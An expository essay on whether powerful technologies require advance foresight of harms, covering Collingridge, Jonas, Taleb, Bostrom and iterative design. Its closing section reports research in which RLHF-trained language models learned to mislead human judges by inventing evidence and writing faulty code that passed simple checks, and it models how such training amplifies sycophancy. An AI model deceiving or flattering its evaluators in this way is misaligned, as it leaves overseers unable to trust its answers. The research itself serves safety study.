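# Whether powerful technologies require deliberate anticipation of unintended consequences

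## What does it mean to anticipate unintended consequences?

An unintended consequence is an effect that the people acting did not aim for, whether or not they could have foreseen it. Writers on technology disagree about how hard the makers of a new technology should look for such effects before putting it to use. Some hold that they should look harder the more powerful the technology is, because a powerful one can do irreparable damage. Others answer that people are bad at foreseeing failures, and that machines and medicines became safe mostly because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. They add that delay also harms people, such as patients who wait for a drug while its maker runs another trial.

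Some of this disagreement is about words. "Unintended", "powerful", "pessimistic" and "precautionary" each have several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning may fail for another.

### Unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable

People can foresee a consequence without intending it, because foresight depends on what they know and intention on what they want. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy knows that the patient's hair will probably fall out, but does not intend it. In 1996 the internet company AOL introduced a profanity filter that stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because of a string of letters in the town's name. Nobody at AOL seems to have foreseen this, but somebody could have by running the filter over a list of place names. A car maker in 1908 could not have foreseen the harm from leaded petrol, since chemists discovered only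 in 1921 that a lead compound stops an engine from knocking.

Whether people can foresee a consequence depends on how much they know and how much effort they put into looking. A team with a month and a test rig may easily find a fault that no engineer could find in one afternoon, so "nobody could have known" sometimes means that nobody made the effort to find out. Anticipation means looking for possible harms and guarding against them before they occur. It can help with effects that somebody could foresee, including those that somebody foresaw but ignored, but it can't directly help with effects that nobody could foresee.

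Unintended effects can also be good. Researchers developed Viagra to lower blood pressure and discovered its better-known use as a side effect in clinical trials. A rule that stops an action prevents its unexpected benefits as well as its unexpected harms, and the lost benefits are easy to overlook because nobody ever sees them.

### Merton's five sources

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton listed five reasons why deliberate actions often have results that nobody expected. The first is ignorance, since people cannot know everything relevant to what they do. The second is error, as when people misread a problem or apply a habit that used to work to a case where it does not. The third is immediate interest, where people want the near result so much that they give no thought to later ones. The fourth is basic values,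 since people who believe that duty requires an act may not consider its consequences. The fifth is prediction itself, which can change people's behavior so that the predicted event does not happen. For example, if engineers warn that a reservoir will be empty by August, the town can prevent this by cutting its water use.

Deliberate foresight helps most with error, because a second person can check a habit or a faulty analysis. It helps only partly with ignorance. Research before use can fill some gaps in knowledge, though it takes time and money, but other gaps can be filled only through use. Immediate interest is harder to counter, because the person who most needs to look ahead has a reason not to, and may foresee the harm and go ahead anyway. Someone with a different interest and the standing to ask about consequences can help. Foresight helps least with basic values, because a forecast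 has little effect on a person who thinks consequences are irrelevant.

Self-defeating predictions are a special case because foresight produces them. They make past warnings hard to assess, since a predicted disaster may not happen either because people heeded the warning or because the warning was baseless. Telling these cases apart takes evidence about what would have happened otherwise. Despite his list, Merton thought that no general verdict for or against the feasibility of social planning was justified.

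### What makes a technology powerful

In this dispute, a technology counts as powerful if its effects are large, far-reaching, fast or hard to reverse. Technologies often have some of these properties but not others. A big dam has enormous effects, but most of them are in one river basin, and it takes years to build. A faulty software update can stop computers on every continent within an hour, but its maker can often withdraw it the same day. People brought cane toads, which are hardly a technology, to Australia to control pests in the cane fields. The toads failed at that and slowly became a major pest themselves over a vast area, and nobody has found a way to remove them.

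Irreversibility needs the most care. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who argues that advanced AI could destroy humanity, explained it with a space probe in a guest post for the economics website Econlib (2016). Engineers can fix a distant probe by sending it a software patch, but if the fault is in the part that receives patches, they can never repair it. Yudkowsky worries that a very intelligent AI with a flawed mechanism for correcting errors would be impossible to fix for the same reason. More generally, people can undo a harm only if the means of undoing it survive. The size of the harm also matters. Losing a probe costs money but kills nobody, so a small irreversible harm is mainly a financial problem.

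"The more powerful the technology, the greater the need for foresight" combines several claims about a technology's effects. Larger effects make a mistake more harmful. More widespread effects leave fewer unharmed places that could send help. Faster effects leave less time to notice a problem, and irreversible ones can't be repaired. A technology can rate high on one of these measures and low on the others, so the case for caution depends on which ones apply.

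### Three things that go by the name of pessimism

Critics tend to accuse people who look for failures of pessimism. The word can mean expecting a bad outcome (a forecast), searching for failures as if they were there (a method), or holding back from acting (a decision).

In *On optimism and pessimism*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) uses the two words for beliefs about whether the consequences of AI will be good or bad, not about how fast the technology will develop. In 2017 he had argued that optimism and pessimism in this sense are both biases, and that a sober observer should have neither. That advice is compatible with searching for failures, which requires neither expecting them nor delaying the work. A proofreader reads every line as if it contained a mistake, because someone who expects a clean text skims over the errors. She may still bet that the chapter is clean,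 and the book still goes to the printer on the agreed day.

The other combinations also exist. A fatalist expects the worst without looking for consequences, and an official who rejects every application shows restraint without looking for them either. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want nobody to build AI that is smarter than people, but in *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page that accompanies their book on the subject, they describe humanity as broadly on a good path and deny that cynicism drives their concern. Their forecast for this technology is as bad as a forecast can be, so they are not an example of restraint without a bad forecast, but they do show that a bad forecast about one thing need not come from general pessimism.

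Searching for possible failures is pointless if no finding could change the plan, so anyone who searches in earnest must be ready to hold back if they find something serious. This is a much smaller commitment than holding back by default.

### Anticipation, resilience and precaution

The usual alternative to anticipation is resilience, the ability to absorb harms once they occur, recover and learn from them. In *Anticipation versus Resilience*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky illustrates both with examples from medicine. A ban on selling certain drugs is anticipation, while an industry that can create new drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience.

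Iterative design means building something, seeing what goes wrong, correcting it and trying again. For example, a software company might give a new version to a few hundred users, collect the crash reports and then release a corrected version to everyone. The method relies on resilience because somebody has to absorb a failure in each round. It usually involves some anticipation too, since the company starts with a few hundred users because it suspects that something will break.

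The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved a harm. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This wording still leaves room for weighing costs. In 1998 a conference of environmentalists at Wingspread, in the United States, went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The legal scholar Richard Stewart classified the versions in 2002. Under the weakest, uncertainty should not automatically rule out regulation. The strongest prohibits any activity that might do significant harm unless its proponent shows that the risk is not appreciable. All of these rules concern what to do while the facts are unclear,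 not how to find them, so a company can search thoroughly for failures without accepting any of the rules.

### Four strengths of the thesis

The claim that powerful technologies require deliberate anticipation can be anything from a platitude to a radical demand. Suppose that a company wants to sell a new pesticide. Most toxicologists think it harmless to people, and one competent group expects it to damage children's nerves. The claim then comes in four strengths:

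1. Look before acting. The company should make some effort to ask what could go wrong. Reading up on related chemicals and listing the risks would be enough.
2. The builder must search for failures. The company itself has to try to produce the harm, for instance with high doses, young animals and mixtures with other products. Waiting for complaints does not count.
3. Assume failure until the builder has shown safety. The pesticide stays off the market as long as the results are inconclusive.
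4. Let the worse forecast decide. The pesticide stays off the market even when most toxicologists have satisfied themselves, so long as the dissenting forecast is credible. The philosopher Hans Jonas defended a rule of this kind in 1979.

Few people object to looking for possible harms before acting, but they disagree about how much looking is worthwhile. A duty to search for harms costs a pesticide company more, but the company can still sell its product once it has searched and dealt with what it found. Assuming that a product is harmful until shown otherwise is a bigger change, because it shifts the risk from the people exposed to the pesticide, who are harmed if the doubters are right, to the company and the farmers who would have used it, who lose out if the doubters are wrong. This rule also needs a standard of proof, since no finite number of trials can show that a product will never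 do harm.

The rule of following the worse forecast is also hard to apply, because somebody can usually make a dire forecast about *not* acting too, in this case about lost harvests. Nobody can use the rule until its defenders explain which forecasts count. Evidence that searching uncovers faults supports the duty to search, but doesn't by itself support the stronger rules. Likewise, the drawbacks of bans are not an argument against searching.

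### The Collingridge dilemma

All four versions assume that someone can learn about a harm early enough to act on it. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, denied this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are obvious, change has become slow and expensive. He called this the dilemma of control, and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

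*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out Collingridge's reasoning as a formal argument. A society can try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they unfold. Both approaches fail, because early predictions are unreliable and the technology has become rigid by the time society reacts. Collingridge's own example was the car. People could have redesigned it without much trouble in 1908, but he thought nobody could have predicted air pollution, leaded fuel or the car's effects on social life at that time. Those effects are now obvious, but few people can do much about them.

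Collingridge attributed the rigidity to technologies coming to rely on one another, so that changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out a political cause too: people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it form and obstruct control. Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for a related difficulty, that legal institutions cannot keep up with technical change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely.

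Collingridge recommended neither giving up on control nor clamping down on technologies early. He did not think the dilemma insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes, and he put little faith in forecasting. Writing on the Technology Liberation Front blog (2018), Adam Thierer, a critic of pre-emptive controls, nonetheless read the dilemma as an implicit call for them. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that work on responsible innovation cites Collingridge far more often than it engages with his arguments.

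Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and with few resources, and the mistake does little harm. He reasoned that the makers of a new technology decide under ignorance. A gambler at roulette can list the outcomes and give each a probability, but a car maker in 1908 could not have listed the consequences of the car. Such a maker cannot maximise expected gain and should make sacrifices to stay flexible instead, though Collingridge admitted that the sacrifices are usually large.

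Croy objects that ignorance on this scale would undermine the remedy too. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring the air for it, or how much damage a late discovery would do. A developer deciding how much flexibility to pay for, and what kind, needs at least a rough idea of which mistakes are likely and how bad they would be. Some goals are also urgent enough to justify a less flexible approach; Croy's example is the search for a cure for AIDS.

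Collingridge's answer was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. This is partly right. Even without a forecast, we can see that a technology built in small units, with little money invested in each, is easier to change whatever goes wrong. But Croy has the stronger argument about how much speed or performance to give up for small units. That depends on how bad the errors are likely to be, so anyone who plans to rely on correction has to do some anticipating first.

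More recent proposals divide in the same way. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes escaping the dilemma either by keeping regulation flexible enough to follow new knowledge or by trying to predict, as early as possible, the different futures a technology could bring. Early debate is possible, since people argued about how a self-driving car should choose between victims in an unavoidable crash while the cars were still in testing. But this does not show whether early debate identifies the harms that later matter.

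Croy rejected the choice between knowing too little and knowing too late, arguing that prediction comes in degrees. When developers know very little, he advised, they should pursue varied designs and make sure at least some are easy to correct. As they learn more, they can narrow the set. He compared the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990. Nobody could predict everything that would follow from the electric car, but its makers could learn from eighty years of experience with cars.

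## Why would a more powerful technology call for more caution?

For most of history people could not do lasting damage on a large scale, and the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, thought that this had shaped their ethics. He quoted a chorus from Sophocles' play *Antigone* in which men plough the earth year after year and the earth stays unwearied. A fisherman in that world could cheat his neighbour, but he could not empty the sea. The effects of an act mostly appeared soon and close by. Ordinary people therefore knew enough to act well, and nobody blamed a careful person for what came of a good deed much later. Jonas believed that modern technology had ended this state of affairs. Set out in steps, his argument from scale runs:

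1. People are responsible for the effects of their actions as far as their power reaches.
2. Modern technology has effects that spread across the planet, last for generations and add to one another, and people often cannot reverse them.
3. The users of such technology therefore have a duty to know its distant effects. Their knowledge should match the reach of what they do.
4. It does not match, because the power to act has grown faster than the power to predict.
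5. Where people cannot know what their actions will lead to, that ignorance is itself a reason for restraint.

The last step is the hardest to defend. A government that cannot foresee the harms of a new fertiliser cannot foresee its benefits either, or what will follow from going without it. Jonas gave possible harms more weight because he believed we have a duty to keep humanity going. Under his new imperative, people must act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He meant it for public policy rather than private conduct, and he admitted that it does not follow from logic alone, since someone can choose to sacrifice humanity's future for a good present without contradicting himself. Anyone who accepts the duty has a reason to give unknown harms more weight than unknown benefits, but only where the harms could end humanity or spoil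 its future. The duty has little bearing on a fertiliser that could at worst poison one lake.

### Fear and the worse forecast

In 1972 Jonas thought that fear could restrain people only from harms close enough to affect them personally. He gave fear a larger role in his book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). The political scientist Nathan Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that Jonas meant a fear people have to cultivate. They take the best scientific forecasts, imagine what could happen to their descendants and let the thought affect them. Jonas called this a "heuristics of fear", roughly a way of learning through fear. In his view, people know what they don't want sooner than they know what they want, so they learn what they value by imagining its loss. He thought that Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* could serve this purpose, because readers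 who recoil from its drugged and contented citizens discover that they care about more than contentment.

Roberto Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, points out that Jonas called fear a useful first word in the search for the good, but not the last, and that he wanted it to make people act rather than paralyse them.

Jonas argued for following the worse forecast because the stakes are large and the predictions are poor. Both reasons rested on the principle that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. The rule is therefore narrower than it sounds, since it would stop a project that might end humanity but would not by itself keep a doubtful pesticide off the market.

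Critics see a political danger here. In the same book, Jonas wondered whether an ecological emergency might call for a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny", and even for deceiving the public for its own good. Dinneen reports that the historian of ideas Richard Wolin drew attention to these neglected passages, and that Kerry Whiteside, who writes on environmental politics, concluded that Jonas's reasoning leads to authoritarian rule. On that reasoning, most people find the science hard and do not want to limit themselves, so somebody else must limit them. Whiteside also accused Jonas of comparing real democracies with an ideal communist state.

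Dinneen replies that Jonas did discuss real communist regimes, and a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books supports him. According to the reviewer, Jonas saw advantages in Marxist rule in theory, such as central planning and an ascetic morality, but found that actual Marxist governments pursued economic gain and worshipped technology. Dinneen's main reply is that the talk of tyranny is itself an exercise in the heuristics of fear, in which Jonas shows readers the government they may end up with so that they will cut back while they are still free to choose. Franzini Tibaldeo also reads the passages as a provocation, with eco-tyranny as the outcome to avoid.

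This is a plausible account of what Jonas intended, but it doesn't remove the worry. Jonas also wrote that the solution would come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which sounds like a plan for when persuasion fails. The five steps above don't specify who should rule, and a parliament could act on them as well as a dictator could. The rule of giving priority to the worse forecast is more troublesome, because it gives power to whoever decides which forecasts are credible. A state that adopts this rule needs some way for citizens to challenge those people.

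### The arithmetic of ruin

Even a small chance of irreversible loss adds up over repeated trials, which is a reason to treat such losses more cautiously than recoverable ones. Ruin is a loss that allows no recovery or further trials, as when a gambler loses his last coin. If each trial of a technology carries a chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% risk per trial, the chance of surviving 100 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

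| Risk of ruin per trial | Chance of surviving 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each trial can look reasonable by itself. The person deciding on the sixtieth faces the same 1% risk as the person who decided on the first, and may well go ahead if the gain is large. This does little damage when the possible losses are ordinary. A factory owner with a 1% yearly chance of a million-dollar fire can stay in business by setting aside $10,000 a year or buying insurance. But insurance can't protect against ruin, because no one would be left to collect the payment.

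The formula assumes that the risk of each trial stays the same, but people may learn to make trials safer. If the first trial carries a 1% risk and each later trial carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. Eventual ruin is certain only if the risk fails to shrink fast enough. A powerful technology can make ruin more likely by raising the risk of each trial or by letting so many people run trials that *n* grows quickly.

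### Precaution for ruin only

The risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, built a rule on this arithmetic. Theirs is an argument from irreversibility:

1. Some actions carry a chance, possibly a tiny one, of ruin for society or for life on Earth.
2. People who keep taking such chances will almost certainly meet ruin in the end.
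3. Ruin lasts forever, so its cost is infinite, while the gains from any action are finite.
4. An infinite cost multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no gain can outweigh it.
5. Waiting for evidence does not help, because the evidence of ruin comes too late to prevent it.
6. Nobody should therefore take such an action without near-certainty that it is safe, and whoever proposes it has to supply the proof.

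The rule covers much less than most versions of the precautionary principle. Taleb and colleagues apply it only to harm that is both systemic, meaning it can spread through the whole system, and irreversible. They leave everything else to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They exempt small-scale nuclear power because a reactor accident, though it can be terrible, stays within a region, and because scientists have studied the risks at length. They think the rule might apply to nuclear power on a large scale. They also apply it to genetically modified crops, a decision many biologists dispute.

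Taleb and colleagues tell the cases apart by whether the harms have a thin or a fat tail. Human weight has a thin tail because nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so no single person makes much difference to the total. Wealth has a fat tail because one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. Where harms have a fat tail, the largest single event can outweigh all the others together, and a long period without serious harm is little help in predicting the next event. Taleb and colleagues cite the financial crash of 2008. The figures had looked stable since the 1980s, but banks had come to depend on one another so closely that one failure could bring down many. Such connections turn local accidents into widespread ones, and an analyst can often trace the connections without knowing what the accident will be.

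Taleb and colleagues argue that distrust of climate models is a reason to do more about the climate rather than less, because greater uncertainty makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and a very good outcome can't help people who have not survived. They add that this matters only where the chance of ruin is appreciable to begin with, so there is no need to worry if doubt raises it from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰.

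Taleb and colleagues use the idea of fragility to explain why scale matters. A fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. A coffee cup survives millions of small tremors but breaks in one big earthquake. If each small tremor did a proportional share of the damage, the cup would have broken long ago, so they conclude that everything fragile that still exists suffers disproportionately from large shocks. One big intervention is therefore more dangerous than many small, unconnected ones of the same total size.

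Harm does not always grow faster than a technology's power. Shoe soles, for example, wear away roughly in proportion to the distance walked. Harm can also level off, since a second bomb on a flattened city destroys little. But many of the things people most want to protect, including lakes, banking systems and human bodies, have a breaking point. A maker who plans to scale up a technology a hundredfold should find out whether doing so would cross one.

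### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wisdom, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

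Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no mechanism reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

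Bostrom describes several ways in which a powerful technology could lead to catastrophe. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, somebody would soon use one. If striking first with nuclear weapons were safe and waiting were not, frightened governments might strike. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, billions of people could cause a catastrophe by driving and heating their homes. And a technology might carry a danger that its makers overlook.

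The history of nuclear weapons shows how the developers of a powerful technology might overlook a danger. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the new hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test would yield about 6 megatons and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

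Of these dangers, only the hidden one comes mainly from a failure of foresight. The inventor of the battery-powered bomb could foresee what people would do with it and still be unable to stop them. If the climate were more sensitive, drivers could know about the warming and keep driving, because each of them gains from driving. Bostrom calls greater caution and more risk assessment a weak and limited strategy. He says they could help against a hidden danger, but only if less careful developers did not go on to build the same technology. He puts more hope in stronger policing and global governance, but leaves open whether their dangers would outweigh the benefit. His hypothesis therefore gives a reason to worry about powerful technologies, but less of a reason to think their makers can solve the problem by trying harder to foresee harm.

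He would rather slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones than stop technology in general. Stopping it would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself.

Bostrom leaves open whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) named the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to find capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is. Nielsen took this for granted for most of his life but now has doubts, mainly because nature has surprised experts before. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the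 American naval academy, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers most fires. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so a little oxygen and a strong spark might set whole deserts alight. The inhabitants wouldn't suspect this until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. Nielsen checked only roughly whether this would work. The example shows that a civilisation could live beside such a danger without knowing it, but it doesn't show how likely it is that we are in that position.

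He concedes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies. He also concedes that people's opinions of it depend heavily on their profession, as economists and security experts start from different intuitions about what can go wrong. He is unsure that the mass surveillance Bostrom describes would be worthwhile, and suspects there are other ways to avoid the danger. Neither of them gives a probability for a black ball that someone could use in a calculation.

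### What a search for faults is worth

The makers of a technology still have to decide whether to look for faults before they use it. A simple model shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the technology has a serious fault, *L* the loss that the fault would cause, and *f* the share of such faults that a search would find in time to fix. The search costs *c*, and the delay costs *D*. Looking first pays when

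*f · p · L > c + D*

In a hypothetical example, a company is about to open a new kind of chemical plant that has a 10% chance of a serious fault. A search would find 30% of such faults, but it would cost $1 million and the delay another $2 million. The search therefore has a 3% chance of finding a serious fault (0.3 × 0.1), so it is worth the $3 million only if the resulting accident would cost more than $100 million (3 million / 0.03). The company does better to open at once if the worst accident would cost $40 million, but if it would cost $1 billion, the search saves $30 million on average.

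So far the model supports the view that more power calls for more caution. But a more powerful technology usually also does more good, which makes delay more expensive. Suppose the loss starts at $50 million and the cost of delay at $2 million, and the cost of delay grows in proportion to the technology's scale. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, first for a loss that also grows in proportion to scale, then for one that grows with the square of scale.

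| Scale | Cost of search and delay | Average loss avoided, harm in proportion | Average loss avoided, harm with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 21 | 15 | 150 |
| 100 | 201 | 150 | 15,000 |

If harm and benefit grow at the same rate, a search that starts with a loss of 50 million never pays for itself, because each further unit of scale avoids 1.5 million in losses but adds 2 million in delay costs. With a starting loss of 80 million, each unit would avoid 2.4 million, and the savings would cover the search's fixed cost once the scale passed 2.5. Greater power therefore strengthens the case for searching only if the losses avoided per unit of scale already exceed the cost of delay, or if harm grows faster than benefit. For example, if harm grows with the square of the scale, the search pays for itself from a scale of about 1.7, even with a starting loss of 50 million.

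Irreversibility has a similar effect, because an accident that ends a technology for good removes all its future benefits, while a delay only postpones them. Consider a search that delays the technology by a year and so loses a year of benefits, ignoring the search's direct cost and any damage beyond the lost benefits. With *f* × *p* at 0.03 as before, the search is not worth the wait if the accident would stop the technology for five years, since it saves only 0.15 of a year of benefits on average. If the accident would end the technology for good, the search is worth the wait when the technology would otherwise have been useful for 34 years or more. Delay can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies while a drug is being tested, so the comparison does not always favour caution this much.

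Bostrom describes a harder case, in which the bomb-makers of the 1940s find a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would burn off the atmosphere, and ten more years of study would establish whether it would happen. In the model, *f* is 1 and *p* is 0.01, so waiting is worthwhile if the loss is more than a hundred times as bad as the delay. The end of all life would seem to meet that test easily. But the Americans feared that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler might not stop for a 1% risk. Waiting could have given him a monopoly on the weapon, which raises *D*. It also would not have saved the atmosphere if the Germans had tested first, which lowers *f*. Bostrom thinks it unclear what the American leaders would have done.

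### Do tiny probabilities forbid everything?

Treating human extinction as an infinite loss gives no way to choose between options when each has some chance of causing it. Suppose someone claims that a new bread recipe could set off a plague that kills everyone. The chance is not strictly zero, so this reasoning would justify banning the recipe. But keeping the old recipe also has some chance of ending humanity, by an equally far-fetched route, so both options have an infinite expected loss. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised a similar objection to strong precaution in general.

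Taleb and colleagues answer cases like the bread by saying that some risks are zero for practical purposes, because life has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. They also ask for an analysis of how the harm could spread across the world before the rule applies. These limits are sensible, but they don't fit the premise that any probability above zero makes the expected harm infinite. If small enough probabilities count as zero, somebody has to choose the threshold, and treating the harm as infinite doesn't help them choose it. The premise that gains are always finite is also doubtful. If the end of humanity is an infinite harm, then a technology that makes it less likely, such as one that deflects asteroids, has an infinite benefit.

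Treating the loss as very large but finite avoids most of these problems. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 800,000 deaths on average, which would justify enormous precautions. A one-in-a-million-billion chance amounts to less than a hundred-thousandth of one death. Counting future generations could make the loss a million times larger and raise the second figure to eight deaths, so this arithmetic alone doesn't rule out precautions against the bread. They are unwarranted because nobody has a reason to think the new recipe is more dangerous than the old one. The choice depends only on the difference between the two risks, and without a mechanism that would make one recipe riskier, there is no difference to count.

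The opposite mistake is to trust a very small probability because a careful analysis produced it. Suppose physicists put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious error, and in those cases the real chance is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times what the physicists reported. Bostrom makes this point about particle accelerators, whose calculated chance of destroying the planet is negligible. The Castle Bravo scientists also relied on a calculation, and it was wrong. Teller's worry about the atmosphere included a specific mechanism, which other physicists could check using only some of their time. A search that takes so little time is worth making even when almost everyone expects to find nothing.

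## When does learning from mistakes stop working?

Searching for faults in advance is less useful when people can easily find the same faults by using the product. Engineers who use iterative design rely on this. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022) agrees that the method works well in most technical fields, but explains why he expects it to fail for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. His examples are useful for other technologies too.

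Iterative design is a loop of five steps, each of which needs something that engineers often take for granted. Suppose a company sells a kettle with a loose handle.

| Step | What it needs | The kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Try | An error that people can survive | A few customers scald their hands |
| Observe | A visible fault and a prompt signal | They complain within weeks |
| Diagnose | Someone who knows what to look for | An engineer finds that a screw is too short |
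| Correct | An agreed idea of success | Everyone wants the handle to stay on |
| Try again | A way to change or withdraw what is already in use | The company recalls the kettles and fits a longer screw |

Learning from mistakes stops working when a mistake is ruinous, because there is no chance to correct it. Harm that appears slowly is also a problem, because the damage grows before anyone notices. If the number of users doubles every year and the harm takes ten years to appear, about a thousand times as many people will be using the product when the first buyers fall ill as when they bought it. Wentworth gives leaded petrol as an example of a slow harm.

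### Paying people to hide errors

Wentworth imagines a software executive who is worried about errors in the company's programs. He pays developers a bonus for changes that reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers find that they can earn the bonus by making the software fail silently. The dashboard looks better, but customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more as time goes on. Learning from mistakes fails here at the observation step, because people don't correct problems they can't see.

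The scheme may still do some good. Say the software has 100 faults, and 80 of them produce error messages. The developers repair 40 of those and suppress the messages from the other 40. Customers are better off with 60 faults than with 100, but the dashboard now shows none of the 60, so the executive has no reason to keep looking.

Organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth's explanation is that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century technology. Another explanation is that a company with too many hidden faults loses customers to a better one, so the market corrects what managers miss. That only works if customers can recognise the faults and the company's failure does not also ruin its competitors.

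### Training AI on human approval

The executive's bonus scheme stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train the language models behind chatbots. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. In 2022 Wentworth called RLHF "uniquely terrible" for aligning AI because it was the only method he knew of that makes problems harder to see. People systematically overlook certain mistakes, so training on their approval removes the mistakes they notice and favours the ones they miss. He expected this to happen even with weak models.

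Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) have since tested this idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by asking people to judge answers from models before and after such training. In one task the models answered questions about a long story, and judges could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other the models wrote programs, and judges had ten minutes to check each one. After training, judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but hardly any more were correct. Judges also became more likely to accept a wrong answer, by about 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs. The trained models invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

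Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in this experiment. In the story task, the program that scored answers during training never saw the story, and the model being trained saw too little of it to work out the answer in 86–88% of cases. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When they fixed these problems in one version of the story task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and accept that training on approval can reward misleading people.

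The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about well-run training. They may better support a narrower claim, that approval favours persuasive errors when the judge can't check the facts. Even this doesn't always happen. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the stories again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its score rose.

A more general account comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows with the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Let *p* be the share of answers that agree with the mistake before training, *m*₁ the average weight of those answers and *m*₀ the average weight of the answers that correct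 the user. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (*p* *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀)

If half the answers agree with the mistake at first, and answers that agree get a weight of 3 while the rest get 1, the share that agree rises from 50% to 75%. If the weights are reversed, it falls to 25%. If only 1% of answers agree at first, the 3-to-1 weights raise the share to only about 3%, because there are fewer such answers to amplify.

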